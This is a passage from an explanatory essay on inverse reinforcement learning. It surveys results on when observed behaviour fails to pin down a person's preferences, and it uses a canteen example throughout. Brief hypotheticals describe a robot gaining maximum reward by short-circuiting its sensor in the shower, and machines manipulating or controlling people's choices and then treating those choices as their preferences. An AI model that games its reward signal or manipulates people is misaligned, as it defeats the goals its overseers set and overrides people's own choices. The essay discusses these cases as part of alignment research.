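But people's discount factors usually aren't known in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studied simulated experts who shared a reward function but planned over different horizons. In a tiny test problem with two experts, each pair of discount factors tested fitted exactly one reward function, apart from a constant. A machine that guessed the wrong discount factors would therefore still get a precise answer, with no sign that it was wrong. About 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks.

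When Yao and colleagues added a third expert, only the true discount factors fitted, and the same was true in their two other test problems. Variation between people can therefore help, provided they all want the same thing. But three real students on the same evening course may differ both in what they hope to get from it and in how long they will wait.

### When the second canteen is almost the same

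Cao and colleagues' theorem assumes exact knowledge of both policies, which would require infinite data. With finite data, it matters how different the environments are.

If one canteen serves strong coffee and the other is the ordinary canteen, about 185 lunches in each are enough to estimate the reward for alertness to within about 0.5. Suppose instead that the coffee is so weak that it gives a cake-eater only a 1% chance of an alert afternoon. The theorem still applies because the two canteens still differ, but the log-odds of choosing fruit are now 0.8 in one and 0.782 in the other, so the same accuracy would take about 1.8 million lunches in each.

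Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a more alarming example. A person wants to be in one of two places, but their actions have almost no effect on where they end up in either of the environments where the machine watches them. The machine could infer the exact opposite of the true reward function, and the person's behaviour would still look nearly optimal under it. A machine that pursued this inferred reward would do badly in a third environment where actions do matter. The two original environments meet the formal condition for identification, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace this yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are.

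Real data can have this weakness. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, studied companies whose profits depend on what their rivals do. To learn how much a rival matters to a company, a researcher has to see how the company responds as the rival's behaviour changes. Liu and Lin showed that if the rival's behaviour varies a tenth as much, the researcher needs roughly a hundred times as much data. To learn how much a combination of two rivals' actions matters, the researcher needs about ten thousand times as much with the same drop in variation.

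They then examined when American Airlines and Southwest entered US routes. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 cases, each covering one route for three months, so the data contained little evidence of how American behaves without it. Even the best-measured effect of the rivalry, which unlimited data would in theory reveal, had a margin of uncertainty about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour.

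### What economists do about it

Economists have been dealing with these problems since the 1980s in a field called *dynamic discrete choice*, which infers preferences from people's choices over time. They often want to predict how people will respond to something that hasn't happened yet. Rawat and Rust, whose review connects this field with IRL, give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had been very high for so long that economists could learn little from past data about how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to simulate the effects of other tax rates.

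To get a single answer, economists often assume they know the reward for one action in every situation. This "anchor" fixes one number per situation, which is exactly as many as the policy leaves undetermined. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction online, for example, Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on a story to zero.

Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor doesn't make the model fit any worse. In the canteen example, a researcher might assume that afternoons have nothing to do with dessert, set the reward for afternoons to zero, and conclude that the customer just likes fruit. The model would fit every lunch before the coffee arrived, but its predictions would be wrong after that.

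Some predictions can be made even though the preferences remain uncertain. Suppose the canteen cuts the price of cake, and the saving is worth 0.5 to the customer. Both explanations predict that fruit's share will fall from 69% to 57%, because the price cut changes the reward by a known amount and doesn't affect what either dessert leads to. They give different predictions about the effect of coffee because coffee changes what cake leads to. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, and by van der Laan and colleagues, that identifies which kinds of prediction are the same whichever explanation is right.

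A machine can also use this uncertainty to decide what to do. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) criticises the usual practice of picking one of the reward functions that fit and acting as if it were true. It proposes choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss. With only the two explanations in the table as candidates, the customer could lose up to 1.0 if the machine brings fruit to the canteen with coffee, and up to 0.8 if it brings cake, so the machine should bring cake.

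The 0.8 also measures how uninformative the record is for this particular decision, so a machine could refuse to act when the figure was too high. But if the candidates are less restricted, the worst case can be so bad that a machine following this approach would do very little, and only better evidence would help.

### Waiting for the right accident

An experimenter who can change the environment can get that evidence quickly. Amin and Singh describe an experimenter who decides what every action leads to. The experimenter first has the person choose between pairs of situations, as in a knockout tournament, to find the best and the worst. The experimenter then offers the person a choice between each remaining situation and a gamble on the best and worst, and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. Because one experiment can include many of these comparisons, fewer than 30 experiments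 would determine the rewards of 1,000 situations, each to within 1% of the full range.

In practice, experimenters have fewer options. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only put up walls in a maze of 100 squares, where the largest reward was 10. They tried 100 mazes one at a time, and even the best maze left an error of more than 5 in the reward of at least one square.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that chooses from a fixed list of environments. It first tries each in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward function, then repeatedly collects a demonstration in whichever environment would most reduce its remaining uncertainty. This produced equally good rewards with as few as one-fifth of the demonstrations other methods needed.

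A passive learner with an enormous record of behaviour may not need a method that works with few demonstrations. For such a learner, Villin and colleagues' more important result is that an environment can make some parts of a reward function impossible to estimate, "regardless of how many trajectories are collected". Choosing carefully among the environments on the list doesn't help if the same parts are impossible to estimate in all of them. Villin and colleagues prove that their method's error shrinks steadily as demonstrations accumulate, but some of it may never go away in environments outside the list.

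A passive learner can learn only from situations that have already occurred. Canteens have served coffee with cake, so the record may well reveal whether people eat fruit to stay alert. But the record includes no choices about the medicines or cities that a highly capable machine might one day create, and ambitious value learning would have to cover those too.

Even when the record includes the right environments, a passive learner has to work out whether they differ in the right way. Liu and Lin's method works only if the company's rewards, discount factor and random influences are the same in every environment, and they warn that differences between markets or periods don't automatically help. The customers at the canteen with coffee might go there because they love cake. Their 27% would then reflect their taste for cake as well as the effect of the coffee, and comparing them with customers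 elsewhere would give the wrong value for alertness. An experimenter could avoid this by assigning customers to canteens at random. A passive learner would have to find people who used both canteens and assume that their tastes hadn't changed in between.

### Same aim, different beliefs

A machine that knew exactly what someone wanted might still fail to predict what they would do in new conditions, because that also depends on what they believe. When someone's aim is obvious, their behaviour can reveal their beliefs, at least about familiar situations. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers wanted to win, and used where they aimed to infer how likely they thought each serve was to succeed.

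Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example in which beliefs about familiar situations are not enough. An AI system chooses between two treatments, aiming to help as many patients as possible. It knows that treatment A helps 60% of its current patients and treatment B helps 40%, so it chooses A. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level, which may change how well the treatments work.

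Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs about how blood pressure, the treatments and the patients' other characteristics interact, both consistent with everything anyone has observed. Under one, treatment A would help 80% of the new patients and B would help 20%. Under the other, A would help 40% and B would help 80%. So an observer who knew the system's aim and had watched all its past decisions couldn't tell which treatment it would choose for the new patients.

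The observer can still conclude from this evidence that A's success rate among the new patients is between 40 percentage points lower than B's and 80 points higher. Without any evidence, the range would be from 100 points lower to 100 points higher. In other cases, the range is narrow enough to rule out one of the options, especially if the new condition was already common among earlier patients.

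Bellot and colleagues wrote about AI systems, but their argument applies to anyone who pursues a goal using their own model of the world, including a perfectly rational doctor. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, but that doesn't help an observer who has only the old record, because both sets of beliefs match it perfectly. The observer would have to ask the doctor or wait for a patient who was taking the drug.

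## Can preferences be told apart from irrationality?

A machine can learn what the canteen customer wants by watching them in a second canteen only if it knows how they turn preferences into choices. It knows this for a noisily rational customer, but real people also forget things, misjudge odds and give in to temptation. The machine then has to infer both what they want and how imperfectly they pursue it from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't do this by observation alone, however much it observes.

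In their setting, the machine is given everything that observation could provide: how the environment works and the person's complete policy, π, including what they would do in situations that have never arisen. It can already predict every choice, so more data would add no information. It still has to find a decomposition, meaning a planner p and a reward function R with p(R) = π. R can assign any number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation, and p can be any rule that turns reward functions into policies. The person always acts the same way in the same situation, but a "situation" can include everything that has happened to them so far.

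### Any reward function fits any policy

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

Let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

Then p(R) = π.

This planner describes someone who would behave the same way whatever they wanted. Nobody is like that, but observing a person's policy can't rule it out. A planner specifies how someone would behave under every possible reward function, and we only observe their behaviour under one, their own. To see how they would behave under others, an experimenter would have to change what they wanted without changing their habits or blind spots.

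The second half of the theorem is that any planner able to produce π does so under some reward function. A machine that assumes the wrong planner may therefore find a reward function that fits perfectly, with no sign of the error.

In Bayesian terms, the machine is missing part of the likelihood:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is how plausible planner p is before any observation. Without P(p), the likelihood is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

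### Five explanations for two choices

Suppose the customer uses two counters. At the first, the cake is in front and the fruit is behind a pillar, and they choose cake. At the second, both are on the same shelf, and they choose fruit. A sensible explanation might be that they prefer fruit but tend to grab whatever is in front of them. The table compares this explanation with four others. Each pair of numbers gives the rewards for cake and fruit, in that order.

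| Explanation | How the planner chooses | Cake in front | Same shelf | What a machine would bring to each counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible (p, R) | Takes the better dessert, but grabs the front one if the other is hidden | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Fruit, fruit |
| Sign-flipped (−p, −R) | Takes the worse dessert, but grabs the front one if the other is hidden | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Cake, cake |
| Indifferent | Takes cake at the first counter and fruit at the second, whatever the rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
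| Greedy | Takes the dessert with the higher immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Cake, fruit |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the dessert with the lower immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Fruit, cake |

All five produce the same two choices. Between them, they recommend every possible way of serving the customer.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three *degenerate*. The indifferent planner contains the whole policy, so the reward function can be zero everywhere. The greedy explanation puts the policy in the reward function, which gives 1 for whatever the customer does and 0 for anything else. The customer then never makes a mistake, and a machine pursuing this reward would imitate them. The anti-greedy explanation treats everything the customer does as the worst thing they could have done.

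The sign-flipped explanation works for any decomposition. Given a reward function, the planner −p produces the policy that p would produce given the negative of that function, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Opposite explanations of the same behaviour can both be believable. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house that only four tens could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice decides to call. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and under both she acts rationally on what she believes. It would help to see what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret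 such behaviour already make a huge number of normative assumptions.

### At least half the worst-case regret

A machine that couldn't identify the right reward function might still look for an action that would do fairly well under every candidate. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a theorem that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). The theorem concerns machines whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot could treat that reward as false and bake cakes instead, but it can't tell whether the reward for cakes is the false one.

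Suppose that the canteen customer's true reward is either 1 for fruit and −1 for cake, or the reverse. If the machine brings cake with probability q, its expected regret is 2q in the first case and 2(1 − q) in the second. Choosing by coin toss minimises the larger of these, giving an expected regret of 1 in both cases, which is half the worst possible regret of 2.

The general proof works in the same way. Let M be the most reward that anyone could get under R, m the least, and G what the machine gets. Under −R, the machine gets −G and the best possible result is −m. Therefore

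regret under R = M − G

regret under −R = G − m

The two add up to M − m, the largest possible regret under R, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Choosing the R with the largest gap between M and m proves the theorem that, whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst-case regret.

A similar theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers machines that have already narrowed down the candidates. In its simplest example, the reward is in one of two places and the machine doesn't know which. The best it can do is alternate between them, which loses half the available reward in either case.

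These guarantees cover the worst case and don't predict how well a machine would actually do. The bound means that if every reward function remains possible, a machine with perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour can't guarantee a better result than one that has never seen them. A machine that guessed the sensible explanation would still do well if it was right.

Everitt and colleagues did not find their theorem surprising, because they had allowed any connection at all between the true reward and the observed one. A reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper noted that this part was already known and advised them to emphasise their new result about simplicity.

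### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

All learning from experience needs some assumption. Rohin Shah told Daniel Filan, in an interview for a podcast on AI research, that without one we couldn't even rule out an invisible evil god who will turn off the sun tomorrow. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, normally lets us dismiss such hypotheses. One might expect it to let us dismiss the indifferent planner too.

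Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for the customer's policy is a million bits long, and each of the simple instructions below adds at most 50 bits.

Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns a program for any decomposition into a program for the policy. If that instruction takes 50 bits and the shortest program for the policy is a million bits, no decomposition can have a program shorter than 999,950 bits.

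A program for the policy can also be turned into a degenerate decomposition by adding a few instructions. The indifferent decomposition ignores the reward and follows the policy. The greedy one scores whatever the policy does as 1 and anything else as 0, then chooses the action with the highest score. The anti-greedy one is the greedy one with two minus signs added. All three are therefore at most about 1,000,050 bits long, which is within about 100 bits of the simplest possible decomposition.

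The sign-flipped pair also differs from the sensible one by only two minus signs, so comparing explanations by their approximate length will not distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. One could count the time a program takes as well as its length, but the indifferent planner runs the policy only once. The greedy planner seems to do worse on this measure, because it has to run the whole policy again for every available action to find the one that scores 1. It can avoid this delay, though, if it can read the program that calculates the reward, find the policy inside and follow it.

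Limiting the complexity of just the planner or just the reward function doesn't help, because each degenerate explanation has either a very simple planner or a very simple reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations, but not a mixture that used the indifferent explanation for some situations and the greedy one for others.

Shah has seen a version of this in practice. He told Filan that his team trained a neural network to learn a planner and a reward function together from the behaviour of simulated people with known biases. Neural networks tend to favour simple solutions, and the team used a single planner for all the tasks, which Shah also regards as a simplicity assumption. Without further assumptions, the network learned planners and reward functions that together reproduced the behaviour, but pursuing the learned rewards earned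 about zero on average, the same as pursuing random rewards would have.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, in any reasonable programming language, the degenerate explanations are close to the simplest and the sign-flipped pair is about as complex as the original. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones (Conjecture 9), and they give three arguments for this.

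The most direct argument is that a sensible explanation contains a great deal of detail about people's mistakes. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, a bias called *anchoring*. A full explanation would have to specify how strong this bias is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate explanations need none of this detail, because they assume people are either always right or always as wrong as possible.

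Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the details depend on who is judging. In a 1984 study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known gambling puzzle, and that some changed their minds after hearing the opposing argument. If the policy doesn't determine these judgements, a sensible explanation has to include them as extra information. The third argument is that people have tried to produce a theory of human rationality for thousands of years, and nobody has yet found a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences.

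These arguments make it likely that the sensible explanation is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the policy, which is also extremely complex. Perhaps the shortest program that behaves like a person works by representing what the person wants and then planning, imperfectly, how to get it. The degenerate explanations would then contain the sensible one, plus a few extra instructions. A strict version of Occam's razor makes an explanation twice as likely for each bit shorter it is, so being only 20 bits shorter would make the sensible explanation about a million times as likely as a degenerate one.

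Applying Occam's razor strictly might also rule out the sign-flipped pair because of its two extra minus signs, but whether those signs make it longer depends on the programming language. Engineers often write programs that minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, and the flipped pair could be the shorter one in a language designed for such programs.

The reviewer who wanted more emphasis on simplicity also called the assumption behind this step strong and unjustified in the draft, but later found the authors' reply convincing. The conjecture seems more likely than not, because there is little reason to expect the shortest description of a brain to have one part for wants and another for planning. If it had twenty parts, someone would still have to decide which ones a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

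Some later claims depend on the conjecture. *toy model of preference bias and extra information* describes someone naming a price for chocolate after hearing a random number. An experimenter might let them choose the number, to learn whether they are biased or enjoy naming a price that matches it. The essay argues that such experiments won't help, because an explanation in which the person is fully rational will always be simpler than the sensible one, which mixes biases and preferences. The fully rational explanation will always be among the simplest, but nobody has proved that it is simpler than the sensible one.

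### A lookup table of everything someone would do

Christiano had reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. In his easy goal inference problem, the machine already has a lookup table of what a human would do in any situation, and has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano considers this problem wide open, and thinks it would be very tough even if the human were making simple decisions in a toy universe.

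The theorem implies that the table alone isn't enough to tell preferences apart from irrationality. Christiano's version lets researchers add any assumptions they find reasonable, but he argues that nobody knows which assumptions would work.

A machine that followed the table would only imitate the customer. To serve the customer better, it would have to identify which entries are mistakes. The five explanations differ on which those are, but they all predict the same entries, so testing their accuracy can't show which explanation is right.

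Christiano also doubts that a model of people's mistakes would be simpler to write than a complete model of their behaviour. He describes human decisions as the product of a mess of interacting processes rather than a rational plan with noise added. More cognitive science might solve the problem, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

### Choosing a better language

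The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so one answer to Armstrong and Mindermann is to choose a language that favours sensible explanations. At the extreme, the single character "0" could stand for the sensible explanation, and every other explanation could take pages. The shortest programs for the same explanation in two languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator between the languages, but a translator can be enormous.

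Armstrong and Mindermann's results apply only to "reasonable" languages, in which it takes little code to apply a planner to a reward function or put a minus sign in front of it. They admit that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

Occam's razor could therefore work in the right language, but whoever designed that language would already need to know which explanations of people are sensible. People may think in something like this language, which would explain why judging someone else's mistake often feels easy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to social skills, which also feel simple but are very hard to describe in code. Language models may have learned some of the same ability from the judgements in people's writing.

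### Planners that work for other goals

Several readers of an essay by Armstrong about this result thought a few obvious requirements would rule out the absurd explanations. One suggested that a planner should be quick to compute and much better than chance at getting what the person wants. This makes sense, since people use the same brain to pursue many different goals.

In the two-counter example, requiring a planner to beat chance excludes three of the five explanations, including the dangerous one in which the customer wants the opposite of what they seem to want. Each planner in the table can be tested on two goals, getting cake at both counters and getting fruit at both. The greedy planner gets the right dessert every time. The sensible one is right 75% of the time, because it fails only when the goal is fruit and the fruit is hidden. The indifferent planner is right 50% of the time,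 which is no better than chance, the sign-flipped one 25%, and the anti-greedy one never.

The greedy explanation passes easily. We could exclude it by assuming that a dessert's location doesn't affect how much the customer likes it, which would leave only the sensible explanation in the table.

However, an explanation that isn't in the table also passes both tests. The customer may prefer cake but take fruit from the shared shelf because they feel guilty when the two are side by side. This planner would also be right 75% of the time, since it always gets the right dessert at the first counter and always takes fruit at the second. Both explanations have the customer choosing well at one counter and badly at the other, so somebody has to say which counter distorts the choice.

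Another reader described picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich, and argued that this one choice ruled out any reward function under which they would rather have stabbed themselves. Armstrong replied that ruling out a specific reward function supplies at most one bit of information, and that many others would remain. If the possible explanations of a person's behaviour differed only in which of 1,000 choices were mistakes, there would be 2^1,000 of them, and it would take 1,000 yes-or-no answers to find the right one.

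Armstrong's estimate is too pessimistic about general assumptions. Assuming that location doesn't affect taste rules out a vast number of explanations, whereas the sandwich only shows what the reader wanted the knife for. But general assumptions also do more damage when they are wrong. The assumption about location could be wrong, for example, because a customer with a full tray may really care which dessert is easier to reach.

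Even the requirement that people do better than chance could fail. Someone who replied to Armstrong's essay asked what a machine should conclude if human actions were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, for reasons nobody yet understood. A machine that assumed people were competent might infer that they wanted that future. The reader who suggested the requirement also noticed that combining a competent planner with a simple reward function tends to pick out goals like increasing entropy, which people do very effectively without wanting to.

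### Brains and evolution

Knowledge of biology could narrow the choice of planners further, because a real planner has to fit in a brain. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss *resource rationality*, a research programme that tries to explain biases as good ways of using limited thinking time. Grabbing the nearest dessert, for example, may be sensible for someone in a hurry. If that is why the customer takes cake, a machine that could search every shelf instantly should bring fruit.

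Assuming that people make the best use of limited thinking could provide a useful starting guess about how they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, in theory, many biases might be optimal in this sense in the environments where humans evolved, but they think this would be extremely difficult to work out in practice. They also object that the approach wrongly assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for. Christiano makes the same objection. He thinks that if there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it is most likely something like reproductive success, and by that standard using contraception is usually a mistake.

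In an example from Armstrong's essay, even a complete description of how an agent works doesn't determine what it wants. The agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then it presses a second button instead. Pressing the switch again reverses the change. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys.

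One reader replied that Armstrong had removed the information that would settle the question. If the agent were a real animal and pressing the switch made it less likely to survive and reproduce, the switch would probably be damaging it. This test is a good way to recognise an injury, and it would help a machine avoid treating the effects of a stroke as a change of values. It is less useful for deciding whether someone who moves abroad and gives up their religion has escaped pressure or given in to it.

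### People agree about what others want

People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often match. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions which they didn't learn from observation.

That conclusion is right if observation means only recording behaviour. It also gives some grounds for optimism, because the assumptions exist, a human brain can hold them, and researchers could try to find them. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

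A machine can't pick up these assumptions just by listening to people call things mistakes, because speech is behaviour too, and the complete policy already includes everything the customer would say. If they complain that they should have had the fruit, the greedy explanation assigns a reward of 1 to complaining. As with the diary entry about regretting the cake, a machine needs a normative assumption before it can treat the complaint as evidence of a mistake.

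Agreement also has limits. One of Armstrong's readers observed that people mostly deal with others like themselves, and that randomly chosen people would often find each other puzzling. So the assumptions friends share might be enough to choose a birthday present, but not to decide what is good for people on the other side of the world.

### Useful descriptions instead of a true reward function

The discussion so far has assumed that the customer has a true reward function that is hard to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether human behaviour is well described in these terms. One of Armstrong's readers went further and argued that if a person isn't built from a planner and a reward function, no decomposition of their behaviour into the two is true, though some are more useful than others.

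This removes part of the problem, because the regret bound compares what a machine achieves with the best result under the true reward function, and that comparison has no clear meaning if no such function exists. We could also accept an approximate answer. We can plan a dinner party by thinking of the customer as someone who generally likes fruit, without knowing whether a complete theory of their mind would include that preference.

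But a description can be useful for different purposes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we treat things as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict what they will do. He called this taking the *intentional stance*. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts it with a "preference stance", which we take to find out what someone wants so that we can satisfy it. All five explanations in the table predict the customer's choices equally well, so we can't choose which dessert to bring by asking which explanation is most useful for prediction. We could choose by asking which is most useful for helping the customer, but only after someone has decided what counts as help.

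Telling preferences apart from irrationality matters more when the machine can influence people. Suppose a manipulative advert gets someone to buy a product they had never wanted. The advert may have changed their preferences, in which case they are still acting rationally, or it may have overridden preferences that stayed the same. Both explanations predict the purchase. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, a naive machine may infer that people really like whatever it has manipulated them into buying.

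Identifying the right preferences wouldn't remove this danger. If the customer prefers fruit but habitually grabs whatever is in front, a machine built to satisfy their preferences could get better results by controlling their choices than by respecting them. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their framework doesn't yet capture ideas like self-determination. If the customer also cares about choosing their own lunch, the reward function would have to include that.

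## Can people's biases be learned from the same records?

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof allows for any planner, including ones that no human has. Human planners have more structure. Psychologists have documented many biases, such as putting tasks off and underestimating how long they will take, and each of these affects many choices. Given a few modest assumptions, a machine with a large enough record might therefore learn people's biases along with their preferences. Learning the biases matters because a machine that ignores one can badly misjudge what someone wants.

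### Nine days to write a paper

Steinhardt and Evans imagined a person called Alice who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works or relaxes. Working gives her a reward of −1, and finishing the task gives her a reward R, which shrinks very slightly the later she finishes. The machine is given the reward for working and has to infer R from what she does.

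Alice relaxes for eight days and does the work on the ninth, which a fully rational person would never do. Such a person would start on the first day if R were worth the effort, because waiting only reduces the reward, and would never start if it weren't.

*Hyperbolic discounting* can explain her behaviour. A hyperbolic discounter cares much less about something a day away than about the same thing now, but hardly distinguishes between a delay of 30 days and one of 31. Suppose that something d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value, that the finished paper is worth 10 to Alice, and that she gets this reward on day 13 whenever she does the work. On day 1, her options look like this:

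working today = 10/13 − 1 = −0.23

working tomorrow = 10/13 − 1/2 = 0.27

She relaxes and sincerely intends to work tomorrow. The next morning she faces almost the same comparison and puts the work off again. On day 9 the reward is only four days away and she can't delay any longer. Working is now worth 10/5 − 1 = 1 to her, so she does it.

Steinhardt and Evans ran inverse reinforcement learning on Alice's nine days with two models of her. One assumed that she was rational apart from random errors. After she had relaxed for six days, this model wrongly put a very high probability on the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, its estimate of R went back to roughly where it had started, because the model now treated all nine days as noise.

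The other model allowed for Alice being a hyperbolic discounter, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. An assistant using the first model might have cancelled the paper on day 6, while one using the second would have had a reason to keep it on her calendar. But the second model did better only because Steinhardt and Evans had already included the right bias among its possibilities.

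Assuming the wrong bias can also be harmful. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take. A machine that tried to explain this with hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

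### How much does a slightly wrong model matter?

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human error, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct estimates of people's preferences. Two groups have studied this mathematically and reached very different conclusions.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the two rank all possible policies in the same order, and 1 if they are exact opposites. They proved that if a machine is even slightly wrong about how much someone discounts the future, it can infer a reward function at least 0.5 from the truth, which they regard as a very large error. This holds whether the person is perfectly or noisily rational.

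The canteen shows how this can happen. Suppose the customer prefers cake to fruit by 1 and doesn't care whether they are alert in the afternoon. Their discount factor is 0.89, but the machine assumes it is 0.90. The machine could add 180 to the reward for eating fruit and subtract 200 from the reward for the alert afternoon that follows. Under the machine's assumption these changes cancel out, because 0.9 × 200 = 180, so the reward function still fits every lunch perfectly. With the customer's real discount factor, the afternoon subtracts only 178, so fruit gains 2, which outweighs the preference for cake. A machine that plans with the correct discount factor will therefore bring fruit instead of cake.

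Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for small errors about what actions lead to. They also showed that two people can behave almost identically and have very different reward functions. For example, someone who prefers cake to fruit by 0.001 takes cake on 50.025% of days, and someone who prefers fruit by 0.001 takes cake on 49.975%. Their preferences are opposite, but a tiny error in the observed frequency would make it easy to mistake one for the other.

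The noise level b is an exception, because using the wrong b for all of a person's decisions only changes the scale of the rewards.

These results show what can go wrong, but some of the cases are less alarming than they sound. Confusing the two nearly indifferent customers is the largest possible error on the 0-to-1 scale, yet they lose only 0.001 per lunch. The discount-factor example needs two enormous rewards that almost cancel out, which few people would find plausible. A machine could start with a prior that makes such reward functions very unlikely. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of their results, but point out that the true one must still be among them.

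Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic, though they constructed a bad case of their own. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, a machine can get a hypothetical person's reward function badly wrong even though the person behaves almost exactly as its model predicts. This happens when the person departs from the model only at the exact angles in the record. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because real biases don't depend on which actions someone recorded.

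They then found a condition under which small errors stay small. Let θ be the numbers that describe the person's reward function. If the condition holds, then on average

(error in θ)² ≤ (2/c) × (divergence between the model and the person)

The *divergence* measures how much the model's predicted probabilities differ from the person's real ones in the situations the person encounters, and c measures how sharply the fit gets worse as θ moves away from its best value. Halving the divergence halves the largest possible squared error, so reducing the divergence by improving the model of the person always lowers that maximum.

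Roughly, the condition requires that making an option more rewarding never makes it less likely to be chosen. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate even better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Some people break this condition. Someone on a diet may buy biscuits they merely like and refuse to keep their favourites in the house, because those are the most tempting.

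The guarantee can also be loose. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the largest divergence that a mistaken discount factor can cause. With two possible actions and rewards between −1 and 1, confusing discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89 could cause a divergence of up to about 3.6. By comparison, predicting that someone will choose cake half the time when they choose it 70% of the time gives a divergence of only 0.08.

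Their experiments were more encouraging than the formula. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a machine that treated them as good pilots would infer the wrong location for the pad. Hong and colleagues gave the machine a series of models of the players, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to a close imitation of the real people. The more realistic the model, the more accurately the machine located the pad.

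However, the machine had to infer only one number in each experiment, such as the position of the pad. Hong and colleagues also assumed that enough data would leave only one possible answer. Skalse and Abate object that this is usually false, and their own examples depend on many reward functions fitting the same behaviour. Small errors in the model of the person are therefore much less dangerous when the kind of thing the person wants is specified in advance. That is often possible for a driver or a pilot, but ambitious value learning would have to work without this information.

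### Learning the planner in a gridworld

A machine could try to learn the whole planner from data instead of choosing a bias from a list. Shah and colleagues tested this in the experiment that Shah later described to Filan, in which rewards learned without further assumptions were worthless. The full results show which assumptions help, and how much.

Shah and colleagues created simulated people who moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares in each grid had a positive or negative reward, and each move had some chance of taking the person in the wrong direction. One kind of person planned perfectly and five had biases. Two of the five were hyperbolic discounters. The naive one gave in to small rewards along the way, while the sophisticated one took a longer route to avoid the temptation. The other three were short-sighted, overconfident about where their moves would take them,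 or underconfident about it. The researchers also made a noisy version of each kind, for 12 in all.

The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and predicted the person's moves. When the researchers supplied the reward function, training adjusted the network until its predictions matched the person's moves. They could also hold the network fixed and train the reward function instead.

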